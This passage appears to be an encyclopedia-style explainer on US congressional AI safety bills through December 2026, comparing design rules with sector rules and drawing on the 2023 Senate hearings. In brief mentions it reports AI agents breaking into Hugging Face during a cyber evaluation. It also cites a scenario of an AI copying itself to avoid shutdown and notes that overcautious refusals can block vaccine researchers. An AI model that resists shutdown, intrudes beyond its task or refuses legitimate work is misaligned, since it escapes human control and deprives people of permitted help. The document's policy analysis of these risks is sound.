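# AI safety legislation in the United States Congress: safety-by-design mandates and sector-specific regulation

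## How Congress makes AI law and where it stands in December 2026

AI safety legislation in the United States Congress consists of bills meant to prevent AI harms ranging from fake intimate images to systems that escape their developers' control. Congress began serious work on the subject in 2023, and two approaches have competed since. One would require the companies that build the most advanced systems to make them safe before release. The other would leave AI to the agencies and laws that already govern the fields where people use it, such as medicine, lending and driving. As of early December 2026, Congress had not enacted a general AI safety law.

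The first efforts produced reports and orders rather than laws. President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI oversight in 2023 and asked Congress to legislate. President Donald Trump rescinded the order soon after returning to office. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group under the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer recommended that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* quotes Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, conceding a perception that "we haven't done anything."

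### Frontier models and the 10^26 line

Many of the bills apply only to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Capability is hard to write into a statute because nobody knows what a model can do until a developer has trained and tested it. Drafters therefore usually use training compute instead, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The common threshold is 10^26 operations.

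The number of operations needed to train a model of the usual design is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, with 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the figure Meta published and is a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks these numbers, estimates about 2 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and about 5 × 10^26, five times the threshold, for xAI's Grok 4 (2025). All three are older models, and the estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are rough because leading developers seldom publish the inputs. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would reach the threshold in about a month.

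The threshold entered federal policy with Biden's order, which required developers to report training runs above it. Drafters like it because developers can calculate before training whether a run will exceed it, and because universities and small companies can't afford runs near that size. But it measures how much computation goes into training, not how dangerous the model is. As training methods improve, a later model can match an older one with fewer operations and fall below the threshold.

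At least one House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, sets its threshold in dollars instead. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the two tests: training must cost more than $100 million in computing at US cloud prices, and an operator offering the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it the year before. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so the amount of computing needed to meet the first test rises without an amendment, unlike a threshold fixed at 10^26 operations.

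The federal government already tests some frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name in 2025. Developers submit models voluntarily, and CAISI has no power to demand access or hold back a release. A later administration could shrink or close the office because it rests on executive decisions rather than its own statute. *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian business daily Vedomosti, describes a House Republican bill that would give CAISI a legal basis and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The money and permanence would help the office hire, but would not by themselves require developers to submit models.

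### From draft to vote

Members of Congress often begin with a discussion draft, which has no bill number or legal standing. On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and computer engineer, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) describes the draft as a way to gather comments from companies, researchers and the public before formal introduction. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that it would have codified existing federal programs and displaced some state AI laws for three years.

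Next, a member introduces the bill by filing its text. The bill gets a number (H.R. in the House, S. in the Senate), and the chamber refers it to every committee with jurisdiction over part of it. A committee's jurisdiction is the set of subjects that the chamber's rules assign to it, and no committee is assigned AI as such. In the House, Energy and Commerce handles consumer protection and communications, while Science, Space and Technology handles federal research. A bill that gives shutdown powers to the Department of Homeland Security goes to the Homeland Security Committee. So drafting choices that look technical, such as which department enforces a rule, can decide which chair controls the bill.

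Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into 11 bills so that each House committee would get only its own subject, according to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. A single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees, and a delay in any of them could have held up the rest. The House Science Committee approved its share in July, but the number of bills it approved is less certain. Saxena first writes that all 11 cleared the committee, then later that only the bills assigned to it did, which fits the reason for the split better. None of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17. The safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require frontier developers to publish safety plans and undergo outside review. It was introduced on July 23 and referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

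Once a bill is in committee, the chair largely decides whether the committee acts on it. At a hearing, witnesses testify and answer members' questions, but the bill's text doesn't change. At a markup, members propose amendments and vote on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Many bills never get a markup. Obernolte's AI Whistleblower Protection Act went to the House Education and Workforce Committee in May 2025 and had not had one by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. In September, Obernolte still hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and for a combined package that could get a floor vote in December.

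A simple majority is normally enough to pass a bill in the House, but the majority party's leaders choose which bills reach the floor. Passage is harder in the Senate, where ending debate on most bills takes 60 of 100 votes. That threshold stopped the Ratepayer Protection Act, which concerns who pays for the grid upgrades that large data centers need. The bill passed the House 417 to 3 on September 16, but Senate Democrats then blocked it on a 57-to-43 vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

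Senators can bypass the longer process by unanimous consent. One senator asks the chamber to pass a bill, and if nobody objects, it passes without a recorded vote. Because a single objection blocks the request, this method works for narrow bills against harms that nearly everyone condemns, but almost never for contested regulatory schemes.

Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. This must all happen within one Congress, which lasts two years. The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and every bill it has not enacted lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text as soon as the next Congress begins, but the bill gets a new number and a new committee referral, and committee votes from the previous Congress have no formal effect.

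### What has become law

Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list updated on August 3, lists one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent, the House passed it 409 to 2, and Trump signed it on May 19, 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's notice. It does not require companies that build image generators to design them to refuse requests for such images.

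Two other bills had each passed only one chamber by the tracker's date. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexually explicit forgeries sue the people who make or share them, passed the Senate on January 13, 2026. The KIDS Act, a package on children's online safety that includes chatbot rules, passed the House on June 29.

Nothing comparable exists for frontier models. When AP published *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) on December 4, several bills and drafts were circulating, including proposals for federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports. AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

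The National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy, is the best remaining chance for any AI measure to become law in 2026. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so members try to attach measures that would struggle to pass on their own. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates federal AI research, became law as part of a defense bill that Congress enacted over Trump's veto.

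By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the new defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. Negotiators then merge the versions and decide which outside bills to include, and party leaders and the chairs with jurisdiction must agree to each addition. On December 3 Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three bills restricting sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to people familiar with the private talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They expected the merged text within days, and both chambers still had to pass it. None of the three bills governs how a developer builds or tests a model. Congress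 also faced a December 11 deadline to fund the government (Defense Daily, *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*), which left little floor time for anything else.

### The election and the president

Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the margins at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers. Because the poll question combined AI with data centers, some of those 56 percent may have been angry about electricity bills and had no view on model testing.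 The poll is good evidence that the subject mattered to voters, but it provides only weak support for any particular safety rule.

The new Democratic majorities are large but not large enough to legislate alone. Democrats will hold 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes needed to end debate in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators if every seat is filled and every member votes, so Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. They will not need Republican votes or the president's signature to investigate. When the new Congress convenes on January 3, Democrats will gain the power in both chambers to subpoena documents and testimony, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) point out in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*.

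Trump says new law is unnecessary. After several heads of AI companies called for slower development, he wrote on September 14 that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies" and that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) found it unclear which powers he meant. His one example was that his administration had stopped Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, from doing bad or potentially bad things, according to Acharya and Jackson in *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*. The example named no law that would let an agency require a safety test. Later that month, he and several technology executives signed a voluntary accord on internal and external safety audits, and AP describes his preference as industry "self-policing."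 House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed with him in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), arguing that companies worried about the pace can slow down without being told to.

Not all Republicans in Congress agree. Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz spent September negotiating a safety bill with Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Sources told Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that the bill was the only viable option before 2027. The text was still unreleased in mid-September, and Thune himself questioned whether it would gain traction. Cruz said after the election that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. In the House, Obernolte still hoped in late November to pass the summer's legislation before January 3, Vedomosti reported.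 Trahan, meanwhile, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, might proceed without Obernolte.

### Who would write the bill

Democrats also disagree among themselves about whether the House should create a select committee on AI, a temporary panel for a single subject. Representatives Bill Foster of Illinois and Ted Lieu of California want one. It would have subpoena power, according to LaCasse (2026) in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Hakeem Jeffries, in line to become Speaker, was open to the idea in September and declined to rule it out in October. By November some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdiction, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite.

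The Senate version became an issue in a leadership race. Hickenlooper withheld his endorsement and pressed both candidates, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, to back a select committee. Van Hollen supported a joint committee of the two chambers. Schumer, who won on December 1, has not taken a position. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics first, and Bernie Sanders, who expects to chair the health, education and labor committee, did not commit. Cruz said that taking the issue away from his committee and others "makes no sense."

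Cruz and the incoming Democratic chairs have an obvious interest in protecting their jurisdiction, but the objection isn't only about that. The Science Committee already oversees federal research agencies, and FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* reports that Zoe Lofgren, the committee's likely next chair, named AI among her legislative priorities. A new panel would have to duplicate the committee's knowledge or borrow the people who have it. The panel's usefulness also depends on whether it could mark up bills, which its supporters have not settled in public. Select committees often can only investigate and recommend, and one with those limits could question AI executives while every bill still went to the same committees as before. If the chamber gave it power over legislation, a broad bill like the Great American AI Act might not have to be split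 into 11 pieces, but the existing chairs would have much more to lose.

Some House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with two Democrats and one Republican as co-chairs and more than two dozen members. As an informal group, the caucus can draft bills and brief colleagues after an incident, but it has no jurisdiction and holds no markups. As of December 4, AP reported, lawmakers had not agreed on a new Senate committee or on whether federal AI rules should displace state rules.

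## What design rules and sector rules are, and the case for each

A design rule legally requires the developer of an AI system to build, test or secure it in a certain way, regardless of how customers later use it. For example, a design rule might require the developer to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon, or to protect the model's files against theft. Supporters call the aim of such rules "safety by design", meaning that the developer deals with a danger while it still controls the system, before users or courts have to.

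A sector rule is a legal duty that applies to AI in one field or use, such as medicine, lending or driving. The agency that oversees the field usually enforces it. For example, when a bank refuses a loan based on a model's output, federal credit law requires the bank to give the applicant its reasons, just as it would if a loan officer had made the decision. The bank has this duty no matter who trained the model or how.

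Design rules are defined by the conduct they govern, and sector rules by the field or use they cover. A single rule can therefore be both, although debate in Congress tends to treat the two as rivals. The debate also conflates whether a rule should cover all general-purpose models or a single use with whether it should act before release or after harm. A rule can have narrow coverage and act early, as drug approval does, or have broad coverage and act late, such as a law making every AI developer pay for the damage its models cause.

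### Four rules on a grid

| | Covers one field or use | Covers general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts before release** | Medical-device review; a chatbot design rule | A frontier audit law |
| **Acts after harm** | A ban on one harmful use | Recall of a model that breaks a rule; developer liability |

Medical-device review is the clearest example of a rule that is both a sector rule and a design rule. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires makers of many devices, including software that reads medical scans, to submit evidence before selling them. The requirement is a sector rule because it covers only medicine, and a design rule because it holds makers responsible for how they build and test their products. Sector rules aren't necessarily lighter than design rules, since some devices can't be sold without the FDA's approval.

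A chatbot design rule might require companies to build chatbots open to children so that they disclose that they are machines and don't encourage self-harm. The rule covers one kind of product, and the company must comply from the first day. But usually no official checks the chatbot before launch, and a regulator or court learns of a violation only when somebody complains. "Before release" can therefore mean that the company's duty starts before release or that the government checks the product before release, and FDA review includes both.

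The FRONTIER Act is a frontier audit law. According to *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*, a Los Angeles Times opinion column, the government could set minimum safety requirements, licensed independent auditors would monitor compliance, and officials could pause a model that posed a "present or impending catastrophic risk." The pause power could apply to a model already in use, so the bill fits only partly in the top row.

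The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which punishes people who publish intimate images without consent, is mainly a ban on one harmful use. None of the four examples fits the remaining category, which is rules that cover general-purpose models and apply after harm has occurred, but one of the witnesses below proposed a recall power that would fit it.

### The 2023 hearings

Many of the arguments Congress still uses come from two hearings of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. At one, on May 16, 2023, Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, asked senators to regulate uses of AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed at the same hearing that they license the most capable models instead.

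The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) is the transcript of a hearing on July 25, 2023. The witnesses were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal researcher who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks; and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. All three wanted binding rules on developers. Their agreement carries less weight because the panel included nobody who opposed such rules.

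### The case for design rules

The case for design rules begins with the claim that the worst harms of a general-purpose model don't belong to any single sector. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) gives the example of a system developed with molecular biology data, which could design medicines or, at a bad actor's request, a biological weapon. The FDA reviews medical products and bank regulators supervise banks, but neither gains authority over a general chatbot just because users might ask it about pathogens.

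Amodei offered some evidence that this was more than hypothetical, from a six-month study Anthropic had done with biosecurity specialists. The study found that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people can't find in textbooks or through a search engine, and that the AI tools of 2023 could supply some of it, though unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that AI systems would be able to supply all of it within two to three years. In May 2025, 22 months after the hearing, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. This is weaker than what he forecast, since a company may be unable to rule out a risk only because its tests aren't good enough.

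Critics can answer that a general model still causes harm through particular channels. A biological attacker needs DNA and laboratory equipment, so Congress could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen every order. It could also require hospitals and utilities to secure their networks. These rules would also work against attackers who use a foreign model or no AI at all.

This objection is good for biology, where comparatively few companies sell the physical inputs, but weaker for computer intrusion, where an attacker can target any poorly defended organization with an internet connection. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. (An agent is a model that carries out a series of actions by itself.) Neither company is in a field with its own federal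 safety agency. Bengio's worst case, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers to avoid being shut down, doesn't depend on any one industry that Congress could protect.

Supporters of design rules also argue that developers are best placed to prevent these harms. A developer chooses the training data, runs the training and can examine the model directly, whereas a hospital that rents access usually sees only the answers. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can also monitor use, cut off an abuser and change what the model will do, as Amodei told the senators. Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, objected that OpenAI's advice to avoid high-stakes uses altogether puts the burden on users, many of whom may have little interest in preventing risks to others.

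But developers don't know what every customer will connect a model to. A hospital that uses a model knows which patients it treats and whether a nurse checks the output. Developers also don't fully understand their own models, and Russell himself described their internal workings as largely impossible to understand. A duty to prevent every later harm would require developers to guess how their models will be used and how they will behave.

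The better reply is to divide the duties according to what each party controls. In written answers to senators after her hearing, *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (2023), IBM's Montgomery said that rules should target the entities "best equipped to remediate problems." She used this to argue for rules on the companies that deploy AI. Her test does support regulating the bank for a biased lending decision, but it also supports regulating the developer for a model's detailed knowledge of pathogens, because no bank or hospital can remove that knowledge.

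The remaining premise is that some harms are irreversible after a model's release. It applies most clearly to open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that training produces). Anyone can copy them, so the developer can't withdraw the model or stop a particular person from using it. Bengio told the subcommittee that training a large model cost about $100 million but adapting a published one to a new purpose, such as trolling, was very cheap. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, said people had already modified Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to make sexual images without consent.

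Neither witness wanted to end open release in general. Bengio called himself a longtime advocate of open source and thought only a tiny minority of open code could be dangerous. Amodei thought the open models then available posed relatively limited risks, but he worried about the risks as models grew larger.

For models that stay on a developer's servers, the case for design rules is that harm could occur before the developer fixes a loophole. Bengio wrote that people tend to fix loopholes only after a person or system has exploited them. Fixing them one at a time is a bad plan if each could cause major damage.

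Amodei himself raised the strongest objection to acting before release. Testers can't easily find everything a model might do wrong until many people use it, and he expected some models to pass their tests and then prove unsafe, perhaps repeatedly. A testing law might therefore delay useful products and still miss the dangerous ones. He proposed combining tests with a power to recall or modify models. That power works only while a model stays on the developer's servers, so tests before release, though imperfect, matter more for models with published weights.

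The Hugging Face intrusion happened while OpenAI was evaluating its agents, before any customer was involved. A law that applied only from release would not have covered it, and neither would a sector rule, because the agents were not being used in medicine, finance or any other sector. A duty to secure systems during testing would have applied.

### The case for sector rules

The opposing case assumes that harm depends on use. *Testimony of Christina Montgomery* (2023) compares AI to a wrench, which people can use to assemble a desk or build an airplane. The rules for those products depend mainly on what they are for. Under Montgomery's approach, which she called "precision regulation," a chatbot that recommends restaurants would face light rules, and a system that influences decisions on credit, housing or jobs would face strict ones. Companies would tell people when they were dealing with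 AI. For riskier uses, they would also test for bias and assess the effect on the public.

Sector rules suit harms that arise from a decision about a person. An error rate that is harmless in restaurant recommendations could be unacceptable in hiring, and no single standard for the underlying model would be right for both. Sector rules also let lawmakers say what they are trying to prevent.

Unlike a wrench, which a mechanic puts away when the airplane is finished, a model stays inside the product and keeps producing its behavior. An engine is a closer comparison, and the Federal Aviation Administration certifies engine designs separately from the aircraft that use them. Supporters of sector rules can fairly reply that this is still aviation law, written for one setting. The harder problem for them is that users can change what a general model is for by typing a new instruction. Bengio pointed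 out that somebody can replace the goal "summarize this report" with a request for disinformation without changing the model. Congress can punish the person who does this, but punishment does little to deter someone willing to kill thousands, and it doesn't apply to an AI system acting on its own.

Montgomery also wanted the law to make developers disclose technical information about how they developed a model, how it performs and what data they trained it on. That duty would apply whatever the model's eventual use, which puts it close to a design rule. She said companies developing AI must have internal governance processes or be required by law to have them. IBM's stated position was therefore less purely sectoral than the wrench example suggests. IBM also had an interest in the outcome, because it sells AI tools to other businesses and many duties on deployment would fall on those clients.

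Sector rules also draw on agencies' existing legal powers and expertise, such as medical reviewers' knowledge of how hospitals work and bank examiners' knowledge of how lenders behave. Montgomery (2023) argued in an op-ed for The Hill that America has a mixed record with new regulatory agencies and that Congress should invest in the ones it has. Existing agencies can start sooner than one that Congress must first create, fund and staff.

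At the July hearing, Russell thought existing law was insufficient for AI and poorly enforced. As an example, he guessed that companies violate the federal Do Not Call list hundreds of billions of times a year, with little consequence. Bengio worried that ten agencies regulating AI in different forms couldn't speak for the United States in negotiations with other countries. He also doubted that Congress could write every necessary protection into a statute in advance, and wanted an agency that could adjust the rules.

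These are arguments against relying only on existing agencies, which could still have a role. Amodei said he had no preference between extending their authority and creating a new agency, as long as the tests came quickly. IBM's recommendations included a way to find harms that current regulators have no power to address. Whether Congress needs something new therefore depends partly on how large those gaps are, and measuring them requires reviewing each agency's powers.

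Blumenthal warned that agencies often become captive to the industries they regulate, and the danger may be greater for a new AI agency, which would regulate only a few rich developers and need to hire their engineers. Russell estimated that investors were putting about $10 billion a month into companies pursuing general-purpose AI, and said that no government agency could match that. The two sides disagree about who may enforce the rules as well as what the rules cover. Blumenthal wanted to let injured people sue as a check on weak regulators, and the three July witnesses nodded when he asked for their support. IBM wanted agencies with technical expertise to enforce the rules, with no private right to sue.

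The third argument for sector rules is that general ones burden harmless uses. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) reports that Brittany Ng of Siemens Digital Industries Software asked lawmakers at a Senate hearing on March 3, 2026, to treat industrial AI separately from consumer AI. She said AI in factories had reduced machine downtime by 50 percent and achieved 99.99 percent accuracy in quality control. These figures come from a company that sells the technology, but her request is reasonable without them, because a system that inspects metal parts doesn't carry a consumer chatbot's risk of encouraging a teenager to self-harm.

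A high compute threshold would avoid much of this burden. Training a typical inspection system takes far fewer than 10^26 operations, so a frontier law with that threshold would not cover its developer. If Siemens built a product on another company's frontier model, the model's developer would carry out the required tests once for all its customers. Those customers would still bear some of the burden through higher prices, later releases and safeguards that block legitimate work, as when a model that refuses dangerous questions about viruses also refuses a vaccine researcher.

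Russell denied any real tradeoff between safety and innovation, arguing that an AI system that harms people is not good AI. He also noted that American restaurants need about ten kinds of permit, yet some 50,000 new restaurants open each year. This is evidence that an industry can operate under permit requirements, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a test that could delay a model for months, or of requirements that nobody knows how to satisfy. Amodei was more careful, telling Blumenthal that mandatory incident reporting wouldn't inhibit innovation but that important tradeoffs exist in many other areas.

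Montgomery's op-ed raised a related concern, urging Congress to keep a few large companies from controlling AI. A developer with billions in revenue can pay for auditors and biosecurity specialists more easily than a university can. A high threshold would exempt most small developers today but would still make it harder for a newcomer to reach the frontier.

### Whether anyone can prove a model safe

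Russell wanted AI to follow the principle he saw in nuclear power, aviation and medicines, that the provider must show that a product meets specified safety criteria before selling it. "If that's not possible, so be it," he wrote. He hoped researchers would eventually develop provably safe AI, which Congress could then require.

An obvious objection is that nobody knows how to build such a system, and Russell largely conceded it for 2023. He wrote that experts could not state a criterion that would exclude only the systems posing an existential risk. Nor did they have an accepted template for a safe design, as nuclear engineers do. The version of his testimony in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023) lists four lines of research that might lead to one:

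- systems that learn what people prefer
- systems that can answer only through provably sound reasoning
- systems built from well-defined components whose combined properties engineers can derive
- formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct

As of late 2026, no developer has a general safety proof for a frontier model. One reason is the models' size. Another is that a proof needs an exact statement of what the program must never do, and nobody has an agreed formal definition of "does not help anyone build a weapon." The same fact about a toxin can help a doctor or a poisoner. Engineers can write such a statement for conventional software. In 2009, Australian researchers proved that seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code, behaves as its specification requires. Researchers have also proved narrow facts about neural networks, such as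 that tiny changes to a picture can't alter the label a network gives it, but mostly for networks far smaller than frontier models. Of Russell's four lines, developers of commercial chatbots rely mainly on learning from human preferences, and he called the existing versions of that method highly porous.

Developers who cannot prove that a model is safe can offer test results, but these give limited assurance. Suppose a regulator wants to know that a model gives dangerous help in fewer than one in a million attempts. If the model fails in a share *p* of attempts, the chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*, so the developer needs roughly three million clean tests. Even after passing them, a service that handled a billion such requests a day could still fail 1,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes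 that the tests resemble real requests, whereas an attacker searches for the rare request that works.

Nuclear engineers get around this by calculating the risk from their understanding of the materials, the design and the backup systems. Russell recalled that their standard had tightened from one major core accident in 10,000 years to one in 10 million years, and no one can run a reactor long enough to check that by counting failures. AI developers have no comparable understanding of their models.

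The objection is therefore sufficient reason to reject a law that demands proof of safety. Such a law would amount to a ban on frontier models in 2026, and anyone who wants a ban would do better to argue for it openly. But the objection doesn't apply to all design rules, because a developer can test for listed dangers, guard its model against theft, report incidents and let auditors in without proving anything about the model as a whole. According to the Los Angeles Times, the FRONTIER Act relies on minimum requirements and audits.

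Russell also proposed a fallback of this kind, a list of unacceptable behaviors that other people call red lines. The list included an AI system copying itself, breaking into other computers, helping terrorists make biological weapons and defaming real people. The government would order any system that did one of these things off the market, and the provider would need a working way to shut it down. He described these requirements as necessary but not sufficient for safety. Legislators can write them without knowing how to build a safe system, just as they can ban a poisonous food additive without knowing how to make a harmless one.

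The terms of the recall are hard to set. Russell told senators that a company should have to show that its system would never repeat the violation, and that the threat of going out of business would push companies to understand what they build. He said the difficulty of prevention was "no excuse." For defamation, that standard would probably remove every chatbot from sale, since any model that writes about real people will sometimes get a damaging fact wrong. A workable law would need to separate events that justify a recall after one occurrence, such as an intrusion into another company's computers, from errors that justify one only above a certain rate.

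Formal proof may become useful sooner for the software around a model than for the model itself. A sandbox, the closed environment in which a developer runs a model it doesn't trust, is conventional code, and engineers can specify what it must block. Verifying the sandbox would address one way a model could escape during testing, though it wouldn't make the model's answers safe. Russell's more ambitious idea, that computers should run only software with a proof of safety, would need new hardware as well as new proofs.

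For now, most design rules depend on measuring risk. Amodei warned that without better ways to do this, the whole regulatory system would be "a rubber stamp," and he asked Congress to fund research on testing alongside any law that requires it.

### How positions have moved since 2023

Anthropic's view of when the law should step in has changed more than once. In July 2023 Amodei wanted new models to pass rigorous tests before release. In a July 2024 letter about SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on frontier developers, Anthropic asked legislators to cut back enforcement before harm and concentrate on holding companies responsible for catastrophes they cause. Lawmakers amended the bill, and in August Amodei wrote that its benefits likely outweighed its costs, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 Amodei called for a federal transparency standard that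 would make developers publish how they test for and reduce severe risks. That is a design rule, but a lighter one than requiring models to pass tests before release. By September 2026 he was among the company heads calling for slower development.

Commercial interest may explain part of the 2024 letter, since its proposal would have given regulators less power over Anthropic before anything went wrong. But the proposal also fits the doubt Amodei expressed in 2023 about the science of testing. If a government writes detailed requirements while the tests are poor, it risks putting the wrong requirements into law.

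Bengio has recommended that nonprofits do some of the safety research, and in June 2025 he launched one, LawZero, which is trying to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.

The shift among legislators matters more for the bills now before Congress. Obernolte co-chaired the House task force that in December 2024 favored relying on sector regulators, and nineteen months later he introduced the FRONTIER Act. He still wants one national standard, and told the Los Angeles Times that companies shouldn't face 50 different state requirements for every product.

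## Regulating AI through existing agencies

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute. The statute defines which companies or products the agency covers and what it can do about them. The agency then writes detailed regulations, normally after publishing a draft and taking public comments, and these are as binding on companies as a statute. It also issues guidance, which explains how its staff read the law but doesn't bind companies. If an existing statute covers an AI product, the agency can act without new legislation.

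Agencies' authority to apply old statutes to new problems has been less certain since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means rather than defer to an agency's reasonable reading. Agencies can also easily withdraw guidance. *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) reports that the Department of Labor and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission took AI guidance off their websites soon after Trump ordered a review of Biden's AI policies. The laws against job discrimination stayed in force, but employers lost the agencies' explanation of how those laws apply to hiring software.

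Agencies also act at different stages. The FDA reviews many products before they are sold, bank examiners examine banks while they are using a model, and the highway safety agency acts mostly after vehicles are on the road.

### Medical devices: review before sale

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a medical device mainly by its intended use, so the same software is a device if its maker offers it for diagnosing or treating disease but not if the maker offers it for drafting letters. Before selling most AI devices, the maker files a 510(k) submission to show that the product is as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market. The riskiest devices need full approval, normally with clinical trials. By mid-2025 the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries, most of them in radiology. Most went through the 510(k) process, which often involves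 no new clinical trial, so 510(k) clearance is weaker evidence of benefit to patients than a drug approval.

A medical device maker needs new clearance from the FDA before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI, which developers update often, so in December 2022 Congress let makers file a plan in advance that lists the updates they expect and how they will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those updates without seeking new clearance.

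After a medical device goes on sale, its maker must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused, generally within 30 days. The FDA can send a warning letter, ask a court to seize the product or stop its sale, and order a recall when serious harm is likely, though makers carry out most recalls without an order.

Congress narrowed the FDA's authority over medical software in 2016. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, some software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if the professional can check the basis for the advice and need not rely mainly on the software. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion so that more advisory software can reach clinicians without FDA review. The FDA also doesn't regulate how doctors practice medicine.

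The case for speed came up on March 3, 2026, at "Less Hype, More Help," a hearing of the Senate Commerce Committee's science subcommittee. Demetri Giannikopoulos of Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists, testified that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable an estimated 800,000 Americans a year. According to Legis1, he said AI tools were already catching aortic dissections (tears in the body's main artery). The estimate is a good reason to worry about delay, but it covers all diagnostic errors, and AI would prevent only some of them and cause others.

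Three of the four witnesses came from companies that sell AI or robots. The fourth, Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, called for more federal research funding. Legis1 contrasts the witnesses' optimism with a warning from ECRI, a patient-safety organization that ranked the misuse of AI chatbots in health care first on its list of hazards for 2026. Medical device review does little about that hazard, because nurses can put questions to a general chatbot that its developer may never have offered as a medical device.

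### Banks: supervision during use

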